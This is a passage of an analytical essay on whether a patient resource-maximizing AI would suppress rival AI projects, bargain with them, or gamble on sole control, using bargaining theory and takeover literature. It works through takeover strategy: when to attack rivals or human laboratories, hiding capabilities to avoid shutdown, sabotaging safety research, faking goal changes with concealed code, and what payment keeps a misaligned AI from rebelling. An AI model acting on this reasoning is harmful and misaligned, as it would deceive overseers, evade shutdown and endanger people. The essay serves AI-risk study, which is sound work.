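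### When to stop waiting

The agent should put suppression first until the break-even point, after which another year of it would lower the risk by less than the loss from a year's delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) derives a rule of the same form for people deciding when to deploy a superintelligence that becomes safer each year while other dangers threaten them. The best time to deploy is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment equals the yearly background risk of extinction.

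To apply this to rivals, let R be the chance that they would win if the agent turned to expansion now. Suppose R falls at a rate γ while suppression continues, and each year of delay costs a fraction k of the agent's prospects. A further year raises the chance of success, 1 − R, by γR. The proportional gain, γR/(1 − R), equals k when the remaining risk is

R = k/(k + γ)

If R starts at 50%, the results are as follows.

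| How fast suppression lowers the risk (γ) | No discounting | Discounting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | waits 42 years, accepts a risk of 1 in 2.5 billion | waits 6 years, accepts 2% |
| 10% a year | waits 190 years, accepts 1 in 500 million | waits 17 years, accepts 9% |
| 1% a year | waits 1,700 years, accepts 1 in 50 million | doesn't wait, accepts 50% |

*Rates apply continuously.*

In the middle row, the impatient agent loses 50 million times as much from delay as the patient one, yet the patient agent waits only about 11 times as long. This is because the risk falls exponentially, so it reaches even a very low target fairly soon. An extremely patient agent is willing to wait millions of years, but it will do so only if suppression keeps producing useful gains for that long.

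Other dangers can shorten the wait. Suppose the agent faces a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that expansion would protect it from. Its expected yearly loss from that danger is 5,000 times its yearly loss from galaxies moving out of reach, which cuts the wait in the middle row from 190 years to about 110. A risk that neither waiting nor expansion can reduce gives the agent no reason to wait.

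The shrinking of the reachable universe also helps with the problem of Hutter's immortal agent, which can always gain a little by waiting and so never acts. Here, waiting eventually loses more than it gains, so even an agent that doesn't discount the future has a reason to start expanding. This depends on Ord's assumption that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. He warns that his limits may not hold if it doesn't, and a patient agent might then have no deadline.

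### Resources for suppression

The rule treats suppression and expansion as separate stages, but an agent has to acquire some resources before it can suppress anyone. It needs compute to find rival projects, energy to run the compute, and enough reach to act on what it finds. An AI that began with one data centre might have to acquire many more resources first.

Delaying expansion by a year would lose an AI only one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, but it could lose everything if a rival grew quickly during that year. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a race to surround the Sun with solar collectors, in which the first collectors power the making of more. Four years of growth multiply the original area by about 80, so a competitor starting four years late would need about 80 times the original investment to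 catch up.

The timetable is speculative, as one commenter objected, because most of the technology doesn't exist. Another commenter thought growth on Earth alone might produce a decisive lead before space mattered. Either way, an agent with capable rivals can't safely stop growing for a century while it deals with them. It has to keep pace with them until it can stop them, after which it can take its time.

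Spreading out copies to protect against local disasters also makes sense while rivals remain, but it takes very few settlements. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and the survivors replace any that are lost. With five settlements, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is one in 10 billion, which is already smaller than the fraction of resources lost by delaying expansion a year. An agent that wanted only this kind of safety could stop at a handful of sites close to home, rather than the billions it would want if it were after as much matter as possible.

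### Colonies and successors as rivals

More distant settlements could become a threat. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, an essay on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban colonies beyond a manageable distance, because independent colonies could undo its regulations and outcompete the people at home. Controlling them from a distance would be very hard. An essay in the magazine Nautilus points out that police would be little use if they took three weeks to reach a robbery. Help would take years to arrive from another star and could take millions of years from another galaxy.

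The Hanson blog essay also points out that one breakaway colony could cancel the success of all the others if it expanded. Suppose an agent settles all 20 billion reachable galaxies, and each colony has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning against it. The agent should expect 20 rebellions, and its chance of avoiding any is about one in 500 million. To reduce the chance of any rebellion to 1%, it would have to cut each colony's chance of rebelling to about one in 2 trillion.

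Whether this should hold expansion back depends on how far a rebellion could spread. If each rebel kept only its own galaxy, the loss from 20 rebellions would be no greater than the loss from several years of delay. Distance also gives some protection. Ord calculates that nothing sent more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region could ever return, and about seven-eighths of the region's volume lies beyond that point. A rebel colony that far out could attack its neighbours, but not the home system. In about 150 billion years, no group of galaxies will be able to affect any other.

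In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone (2025) worries about dangers that would not stay local, such as self-replicating machines or vacuum decay. If any colony could start a catastrophe that destroyed a whole galactic civilization, the chance of one eventually doing so would rise with the number of colonies and the time they have. JordanStone considers such a catastrophe almost inevitable without extremely widespread and effective government.

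An AI could try to avoid conflict between its colonies by sending copies of itself, which human settlers can't do. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* raises the possibility that identical AI systems in every star system would all do roughly the same thing. Copies that shared the goal of making paperclips would have little to fight about. But they would have to keep that goal for billions of years, and competition might favour those that didn't. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argued that selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, because those that spread most successfully will be the ones found there. A copy that skipped the checks on its goal and launched new ships sooner could get ahead of the copies that did the checks.

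The copies could police each other, but only while most of them are loyal. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that monitor other AIs. As the number of misaligned AIs grows, fewer honest monitors remain to catch them, so the misaligned AIs die out if their share is below a certain threshold and take over if it is above. The model concerns AIs that share a world with humans, but an empire of copies would face a similar tipping point, and a distant group of copies might pass it long before anyone at home found out.

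A more capable successor raises the same problem even if it is nearby. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, since an improved AI would threaten the original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens people. In a shorter version, Salib points out that if the improvement changed the AI's goals, the successor would want to keep the new ones. The argument is strongest for a complete redesign. Running the same program on more processors needn't change its goal, and a goal as simple as counting paperclips may be easier to check in a successor than a complicated human goal.

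An AI that spends 50 years checking its successor may lose to a rival that doesn't check, so it may have to skip the check too. If it stops its rivals first, it can spend the 50 years for a loss of one part in 100 million. Having time to improve itself safely is a reason to suppress rivals early, even if the AI plans to become much more capable later.

A singleton might hold back other technologies for similar reasons. *The Superintelligent Will* suggests that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid inventions that would help rebels, even if they also had good uses. The stopping rule also applies to distant colonies. The agent should delay them as long as another year's work on their reliability is worth more than the galaxies it would lose by waiting. Expanding aliens would complicate this, since an agent that stayed at home too long might meet them at a disadvantage.

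### Telling the two motives apart

A patient maximizer ultimately seeks resources, so we can learn little about its plans from seeing it gather them. It is more useful to compare it with an AI that gathers resources as fast as it can and responds to other projects only when they hold or compete for something it could use.

An AI would want compute and energy early on, whether to suppress rivals or to expand. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI systems that companies use internally, says more computing power would be useful to a system with almost any complex objective. The report describes scheming as pursuing misaligned goals while pretending to be aligned, and it lists accumulating compute separately from sabotaging safety research to prevent the development of better-aligned systems. The sabotage looks more like rival suppression, though an AI might do it only to avoid being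 replaced.

Concealment does not help distinguish the motives. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* also models a case in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and can expect to gain more than they lose by hiding their capabilities, all of them do so in every equilibrium of the kind the model considers, whether they are aligned or not. Unused resources are also poor evidence, since an AI might be saving them for when the universe is colder.

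Even an attack on a competitor may have nothing to do with security. Bostrom warns in his note on singletons that a race to colonize space could use up resources that everyone wants, and an AI that cared only about resources would have reason to prevent that. An AI seeking security would differ from one seeking resources in whom it acts against and what it gives up to do so.

| Early behaviour | If sole control comes first | If gathering resources comes first |
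|---|---|---|
| Acquiring compute and energy | Yes, as far as suppression and defence require | Yes, for as long as it pays |
| Hiding capabilities | Yes, if discovery would bring a shutdown | Yes, for the same reason |
| Choice of targets | Projects that might catch up, however little they own | Owners of useful resources, however harmless |
| Hardware it can't keep safe from rivals | Puts it out of use | Uses it while it can |
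| Distant colonies | Waits until they are reliable | Sends them as soon as they pay |
| More capable successors | Waits until it has checked their goals | Builds them as soon as they would gather more |

The clearest sign that an AI put suppressing rivals ahead of expansion would be giving up resources to stop a competitor. If it repeatedly passed over rich, harmless targets to stop poor but promising laboratories, its behaviour would be hard to explain as merely gathering resources. Not seeing this would tell us less, because a weak AI might have reason to wait before acting against anyone.

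## The case for settling with rivals

A patient maximizer wants to end the danger that a rival will take control, and a settlement that both sides could trust would end it as surely as eliminating the rival would. In the earlier model, an agent that discounts at 0.1% a year and lives with a 1% hazard would gain from a lasting settlement that left it only a tenth of the resources. But it might gain more by attacking, so the case for settling has to show that a deal is better than attacking, as well as better than living with the threat.

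### Why a deal can beat a fight

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off if they could agree beforehand to the outcome the war would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability q, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is then worth q − a to A and 1 − q − b to B. If they instead agree that A keeps a share s and B gets the rest, both do better than by fighting whenever

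q − a < s < q + b

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. At 0.7, each side is 0.1 better off than if they fought. The range exists because the two sides can share what the war would have destroyed, even if one side is much stronger. If A would win 99 times in 100 and each side would lose 0.01 in the fighting, both would still prefer a deal that gave A 0.985.

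The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. An agent that values resources in proportion to their amount meets this condition, and a risk-averse one has even more reason to settle. The prize must also be divisible. Two agents can't both be the only decision-maker, but they can easily divide the matter and energy that sole control would secure. Rivals can also draw lots for something they can't split. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts and so avoided internal wars.

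The range of acceptable settlements depends on how much each side would lose in a war, and an agent that doesn't discount the future cares about little except permanent losses. If a war only delayed expansion by a century, each side would lose about one part in 50 million, and the range would be so narrow that a modest disagreement could eliminate it. The case for settling is much stronger if a war might destroy something neither side could replace.

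### Becoming one decision-maker without a victor

Rivals that settle can coexist or combine. Two AIs that agree to set up a joint authority strong enough to overrule them both would create a singleton, since a singleton needn't be a dictatorship.

They could also build a successor AI whose goal is to act according to their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake" in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. A 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, includes the written specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might bargain over.

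In the most thorough kind of merger, the parties change their own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical alliance between a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer. Each rewrites its goal to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Neither then has a motive to betray the other, and both expect the universe to end up with more of each object than it otherwise would.

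The formula for the shared goal needs care. Suppose the paperclip maximizer is the stronger, and the two agree to maximize 0.7 × paperclips + 0.3 × thumbtacks. If a paperclip and a thumbtack take the same amount of metal, every gram is worth more as a paperclip, and the merged agent will never make a thumbtack. Even with equal weights, it would make only whichever was slightly cheaper. A formula that does divide the metal in proportion to strength is

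paperclips^0.7 × thumbtacks^0.3

This is largest when 70% of the metal goes into paperclips and 30% into thumbtacks. The two agents could also draw lots, with odds of 70 to 30, and both adopt the winner's goal. If they are risk-neutral, the lottery is worth exactly as much to each of them as the split. A weighted sum works better when the goals are compatible, as with the people who wanted red things and cubes.

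Miller and colleagues also describe how an agent could lose everything it originally valued through a series of voluntary mergers. The two allies meet a powerful third AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their half-and-half goal, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer ends up working to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have protected itself by including a condition in the first merger that ruled out any later change that was worse by its original goal.

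### Why rational agents might still fight

If a better deal is always available, rational agents must have a reason for missing it. Fearon finds two reasons convincing. One is private information and an incentive to lie about it. The other is a commitment problem, where a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and a reason to break it.

Suppose B thinks A has a 0.4 probability of winning, while A correctly estimates 0.7. B will insist on at least 0.5 of the prize and A on at least 0.6, so no split satisfies both. They could resolve this by sharing what they know, since rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. But each gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a battle plan to an enemy may ruin the plan.

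Talk alone may do nothing to prevent war. Fearon analyses a game in which A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing how much a war would hurt B. He proves that letting B make an announcement first changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. B wants to seem willing to fight whether or not it is, so A has no reason to believe the announcement.

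He illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeating the encounter doesn't help, however much they care about the future, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate. The same applies to any agent that would lose control permanently.

An advantage from striking first can therefore rule out a deal even when both sides know the odds. In the last row of the table, A wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if B does. The gap of 0.3 is larger than the two sides' combined losses from the war, so at least one side would gain by attacking under any split.

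| Situation (war costs each side 0.1) | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that A wins with probability 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B thinks that A wins with probability 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | none |
| Striking first changes the odds by 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.65 | none |

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been large enough to eliminate the bargaining range. He thinks they more often narrow it and make other problems harder to solve. An AI that could disable a rival's data centres within minutes might have a larger first-strike advantage than any army has had.

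In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to conflict between people and AIs of roughly human ability, and concludes that both kinds of failure are especially likely. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and some weapons, such as biological ones, might be useless against machines. People also have little insight into how trained systems pursue their goals, and those systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

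The two sides might reason differently even from the same evidence. Goldstein also expects some people to assume that an AI will always be docile. A leader who believed this would put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no one to bargain with. Two AIs of similar design might avoid some of these misunderstandings, but they too would have no record of past wars and would have good reason to hide their capabilities.

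The commitment problems arise mainly because AIs grow more capable. They improve as developers give them more computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves. Some bargains would also change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker and can expect worse terms next time, while people who let an AI improve itself become the weaker side. Fearon describes the same difficulty with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. It refused largely because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war.

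Goldstein adds that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. Countries can agree to spare civilians because each has civilians to lose, but AIs may have no equivalent, and their data centres may be in human cities. By Fearon's reasoning, this gives both sides more reason to avoid war, because they gain more by avoiding a more destructive one. Goldstein's proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, so that each side would have borders to respect.

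### Making peace worth more than attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a solution in law. They model people and AIs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace.

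A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A legal right not to be switched off is also weak, because everything it gives AIs comes at the expense of people, who would be tempted to withdraw it. Whether it works depends on the exact payoffs. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could prevent an attack. People would have to transfer at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, but the AIs would attack if left alone.

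Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Corporations and nation-states already have such rights, according to a summary published by the Institute for Law & AI. An AI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides richer, so an attacker would lose the profits from all future trade.

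With their numbers, trade has to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000 before an agent that expects its rival to keep the peace will do the same. Even then, mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side would therefore need some reason to expect the other not to attack.

The argument is weaker for a patient maximizer than for the AIs that Salib and Goldstein mostly have in mind. If people had useful things to sell for the next thousand years, a patient AI would weigh that trade against resources it could use for billions of years. Salib and Goldstein answer a related worry with comparative advantage. An AI that does everything better than people can still gain by concentrating on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. This gives the AI a good reason to trade with people who own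 land and power stations, but not to leave them that property if it could take it and use it better. Trade might still delay an attack long enough for the two sides to find a more durable arrangement.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to AIs of moderate power, for which an all-out attack would be risky. An AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking.

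### Agents that can inspect and bind each other

People have to judge each other's promises by reputation and behaviour, but AIs may have better methods. Clifton suggests that two AIs could make copies of themselves and let each examine the other's copy until satisfied. If one AI had a weakness it could not safely reveal, the copies could inspect each other in private and send back only what the two AIs needed to reach a bargain.

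Earlier results in game theory show that, in principle, agents always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing if they can make binding promises that depend on what others promise, reveal information on agreed conditions, and draw lots where necessary. War would then never be their only rational outcome.

Clifton gives several reasons why such agents might fight anyway. Making an AI transparent could take so long that it would fall behind its rival. AIs might learn to start a destructive war before they learn to inspect each other. Very complex agents might be unable to prove how willing they are to fight if the only way to check is to run vast simulations of them. The first two reasons apply to the early period when, according to the case for suppression, an AI would be most tempted to act.

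Binding promises can also cause wars. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs, Alice and Bob, choose the programs that will bargain for them. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will give in, and otherwise accept no less than 50%. Bob might already have committed to accepting no less than 70%. Their programs would then fight, even though each side knew what the other would do. Alice might try to prevent this by making her own commitments before looking at Bob's, so that he couldn't influence her by going first, but Bob might do the same.

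A commenter on the essay proposes milder penalties. Suppose each side demands 51% and destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half point of the other's share for each point its own final share falls below 51%. If they split the prize evenly and carry out these penalties, each ends up with 47%. That wastes 6% of the prize, but all-out war might have destroyed far more. Clifton suggests a similar safeguard, in which agents agree in advance to a second round of bargaining in case their first commitments clash. He also warns that partly improving agents' ability to make commitments could do harm by encouraging them to make and carry out more threats.

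Changing its own goal is the most convincing promise an agent can make if the change is real, but the agent would do better by faking it. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that hides a virus near its code and then truly adopts a shared goal, which the virus will later replace with the old one. Examining the AI's current motives would reveal nothing wrong. Other AIs would know that this was possible and would trust any change of goal less, so an honest AI would have to use resources to prove that it had no hidden way to restore its old goal.

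An AI would also change its goal only if other agents could observe the change and were powerful enough to make their cooperation valuable. An AI that was by far the strongest would have no reason to do so. Changing goals therefore suits agents of similar power, whereas the case for suppression mostly concerns an AI with a large lead.

### A rival that is growing fast

An agent that is the stronger today may refuse a fair deal because it expects to be the weaker tomorrow. Fearon works out when it will attack. Let p₁ be the chance that the rival would win a war now, and p₂ its chance from the next period onwards. The agent attacks at once if

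δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the agent's cost of war, measured against what the whole prize yields in one period. As δ approaches 1, this reduces to p₂ > p₁, so a fully patient agent would attack a rival that was going to become even slightly stronger.

That result is so severe partly because Fearon assumes the rival can make take-it-or-leave-it demands once it is stronger. The rival then keeps everything that both sides save by avoiding war. Suppose instead that they will split the saving equally, and that each would lose 0.1 of the whole future prize by fighting. The agent would win with probability 0.7 today, so attacking now is worth 0.6 of the prize. If it waits, it can expect a share equal to its chance of winning at that time. It will accept peace as long as it doesn't expect that chance to fall below 0.6.

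A fast-growing rival AI could soon push the agent's chance of winning below 60%. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and the agent starts with 70 units to the rival's 30. If the rival's strength doubles every six months while the agent's stays the same, the agent's chance falls to 60% in just under four months and to 37% within a year. If the two needed a year to design and check a merger, the agent would have to decide whether to attack long before they finished.

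The rival doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has reason to help. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, and that European powers that won territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. A rival AI could hand over chips or pause its training while the two sides negotiated. Unlike territory, a better algorithm could be shared without the rival losing the use of it. These concessions work only if the agent can check that the rival is holding nothing back, and algorithms are much harder to detect than armies.

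Gradual growth is also easier to bargain over than sudden growth, because the parties can adjust the terms as they go. For this reason, Goldstein counts jumps in ability among the most dangerous power shifts.

An agent facing a fast-growing rival would do better to change the rival's goal than to sign a treaty with it. A treaty relies on threats of punishment, which become less effective as the rival outgrows those who would enforce it. But if the rival has truly come to share the agent's values, it should keep them however powerful it becomes. The agent has to be sure the change is real before the balance of power shifts too far, and believe that no hidden mechanism will later restore the old goal.

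### A rival that nobody has built

An AI that doesn't exist yet can't show anyone its code, change its goal or sign a treaty. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, the bargaining begins when each agent knows which program the other has committed to, which can't happen with an unbuilt rival. An unbuilt rival also has no strength to bargain with. If the agent could almost certainly prevent the rival's creation by giving up a billionth of the prize, Fearon's formula gives no reason to offer the rival more than about a billionth.

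The agent could make a deal with the people who might build a future rival, offering governments and laboratories wealth or protection in exchange for stopping their projects. Commercial pressure might stop some projects without a deal. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that the first AI with general human-level abilities may crowd out investment in others. But most of the danger could remain if even one determined group carried on.

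An agreement with many signatories would also be more likely to be breached. If 1,000 organizations signed, and each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of secretly breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 63%.

The builders' ability to create a rival may be the main reason the agent has to treat them well. Once they give it up, they have little left to hold the agent to its side of the deal. They are in a similar position to the Finns with their islands. In a footnote on strategic territory, Fearon says that such disputes lead to war only if even the smallest feasible transfer would sharply change the odds of winning. Otherwise, the two sides can exchange concessions in small steps. People could give up chip factories one by one in exchange for safeguards of equal value, but this would stop working if a single remaining project could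 produce a superintelligence.

An agent could instead make a standing offer of a share of the resources to any new AI that proved it had adopted a joint goal. The newcomer would not have to sign anything, and the offer might persuade builders to design AIs that would join the agent instead of fighting it. But it would also reward people for creating more AIs. If every newcomer received 1%, a hundred laboratories would have reason to build one. Paying people not to build AIs has a similar problem, since anyone with enough chips could threaten to start a project and ask for money to stop.

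Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that expected to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe one day might treat life on Earth well to show them what kind of agent it was. This might restrain how it treats people, but it gives the AI no reason to tolerate a laboratory about to build a competitor.

Settlement therefore works best between powers that already exist, are similarly strong and can check whether the other is keeping its promises. It could spare them a war, but it wouldn't remove their interest in preventing new rivals. Two merged AIs would have as much reason as either one alone to stop a third from appearing, and more resources to do it with.

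## The case that sole control is a bad gamble

Sceptics think even a patient agent would often not seek sole control. Some doubt that any single project could get far enough ahead to succeed. Others argue that many agents would gain too little from the extra resources to risk the share they already had.

### Can one project outgrow the rest?

In a guest contribution to the 2014 discussion in KatjaGrace, Christiano questioned whether one group could gain a decisive lead, given how technology usually spreads. He argued that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its small size. The group also usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it, because technology is worth more when more people use it. In a war, the group might keep its technology to itself, but coalitions would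 form and share theirs until only a handful of factions were left. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

One reader replied that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could defeat the main armies or steal wealth faster than the world economy created it. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to theft or war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs. He saw one realistic route, a sudden change in what resources matter. If AI research quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, later pointed out that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with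 an AI that advises one of them and somehow ends up in charge, which would require skill at manipulation but not a lead in productivity.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, adds that rivals don't have to match a leader to stop it. They only need enough capability to counter it, which usually takes less time to develop than the ability to dominate. A leader also needs time to turn a breakthrough into power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody tested a bomb until 1945, and competitors can use such an interval to work from the same published science. The leader may also not know about secret projects, which make an attempt at sole control less likely to succeed but also make it more dangerous to leave the world as it is.

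Wu's argument is weaker if AI progress accelerates. Bostrom expected that a project starting only slightly behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence, because the leader would be improving much faster by then.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a leader could win through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn output into more labour and labour into more output, so its growth rate rises as it gets larger. The essay illustrates this with the formula

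Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets the pace. Under this formula, a rival that starts at half the leader's size has only doubled its output by the time the leader's becomes infinite. (Real growth would hit physical limits first.)

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. The leader must therefore start with more than half the world's output and stop others from copying its technology. Forethought, a research organization, thinks a leading country could probably do this, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort. A reader of its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong thought it would take less effort, because leaks and spying happen at a human pace and wouldn't speed up a hundredfold when the leader's progress did.

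According to the essay, a single company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and before losing that monopoly it would have to accumulate more physical capital than the roughly $400 trillion everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Forethought originally expected capital to double about once a year soon after AI reached human level. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. A later note calls success more plausible, because the company would probably be using AI that had already greatly improved its own software. The company would also have to keep governments from intervening while its industrial power grew.

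In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economic blocs thousands of times under widely varying assumptions. The gap between them eventually closed in about 20% of runs. The leader was at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital could adjust. Of those extreme cases, 96% involved self-reinforcing AI progress.

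These percentages depend on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma sampled the strength of the feedback from AI progress evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made progress self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs. The simulations are more useful for judging what a follower can do. Sytsma reran the extreme cases with the follower restricting the leader's technology and hardware once the leader was five times richer. The toughest restrictions prevented 93% of extreme outcomes when progress wasn't self-reinforcing, but only 12% when it was. Countering a leader may therefore be as easy as Wu expects if AI progress isn't self-reinforcing, but nearly hopeless if it is.

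Poor odds today might only lead an AI to postpone an attempt at sole control. If its chance of success were 5% now and 50% in 30 years, it would lose almost nothing by waiting, as long as no rival won in the meantime.

Poor odds alone do not make the gamble a bad one, because a weak agent can also expect a smaller share if it settles. If ten equally strong AIs competed for sole control, each would have a 10% chance of winning everything, and an equal division would also give each 10%. How strongly an AI prefers the division depends largely on its attitude to risk.

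### Why many goals might make an agent cautious

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that an AI with a lower chance of defeating humanity would also have less motive to try. Its choice would depend on how much it valued cooperation compared with victory and defeat. People could therefore reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands took few resources to satisfy.

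In the 2011 abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman claimed that AIs with very different goals would be risk-averse about resources, apart from a narrow class of exceptions. A risk-averse AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win a conflict.

Anna Salamon explained the reasoning in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a conference talk on this work with Shulman. She imagined an AI that wants as many copies of a particular genome as possible, up to some number n. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, the AI will prefer a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If it needs the entire universe to make n copies, it will take the 10% chance.

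If n is far larger than the known universe could hold, the AI might care most about the tiny chance that undiscovered physics would give it access to vastly more resources. Salamon's example was a one in 10²⁰ chance of making 10²⁰⁰ copies. The AI would then value the known universe mainly as a place to experiment, and a universe twice as large wouldn't make a discovery twice as likely.

That case is the important one for a patient maximizer, because no n would satisfy it. Suppose its chance of making the discovery rises with the square root of the resources it puts into the search. A quarter of the universe would then give it half the chance that the whole universe would, so it would turn down a gamble on sole control unless the odds were better than even. But this assumes that a rival's experiments don't matter. If whoever found the new physics first could keep everyone else out, sharing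 the universe would give a rival the resources to get there first. The argument also relies on the same fanatical reasoning about tiny probabilities that makes the case for suppression look strange.

People are often cautious about gambling for large prizes. Salamon mentions Posner's question of whether someone would choose a happy life in the United States or a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years. Most people reportedly choose the happy life. Salamon would take the gamble, but expected almost anyone to choose the happy life if the chance were as low as one in 10²⁰.

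The faster extra resources lose their value to an agent, the more cautious it is. The table shows the guaranteed share of the universe that different agents would value as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it.

| How value rises with resources | Guaranteed share worth as much as a 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|
| In proportion | a half |
| With the square root | a quarter |
| With the logarithm | one ten-billionth |
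| In proportion up to a trillionth of the universe, then not at all | half a trillionth |

*The logarithmic row assumes that the universe holds 10²⁰ times what the agent would have after failing.*

An agent with logarithmic utility would settle for very little here, but because its utility has no upper limit, it would always gamble for a large enough prize. Only an upper limit on utility prevents this. A patient maximizer whose output rises in proportion to its resources is in the first row, so it is one of Shulman's exceptions unless it hopes for new physics.

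### Paying an AI not to rebel

An AI company might try to build this caution into its AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) starts with an AI that has acquired the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, and has a 50% chance of seizing the universe if it tries. If the AI is risk-neutral, people would have to promise it more than half the universe to prevent an attempt. That is far too much to give up, and handing it over might help the AI take the rest. The AI also might not believe the promise.

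The proposal is to train AIs so that their choices roughly follow the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility starts at 0 and never exceeds 1. With α = 0.01, $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63 and $394 gives it 0.98.

Now suppose this AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of winning everything and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it cooperates, people promise to pay it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will. The whole universe gives it a utility of almost exactly 1, so rebelling is worth 0.5. It will cooperate if

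0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which simplifies to

x > 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.2

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. The AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe.

With a chance of payment p and a chance of successful rebellion q, the necessary offer is

x > (1/α) ln(p/(p − q))

This has a solution only if p is greater than q.

| Chance of success (q) | Chance of payment (p) | Offer needed if α = 0.01 | Offer needed if α = 0.000001 |
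|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | $70 | $700,000 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | $471 | $4.7 million |
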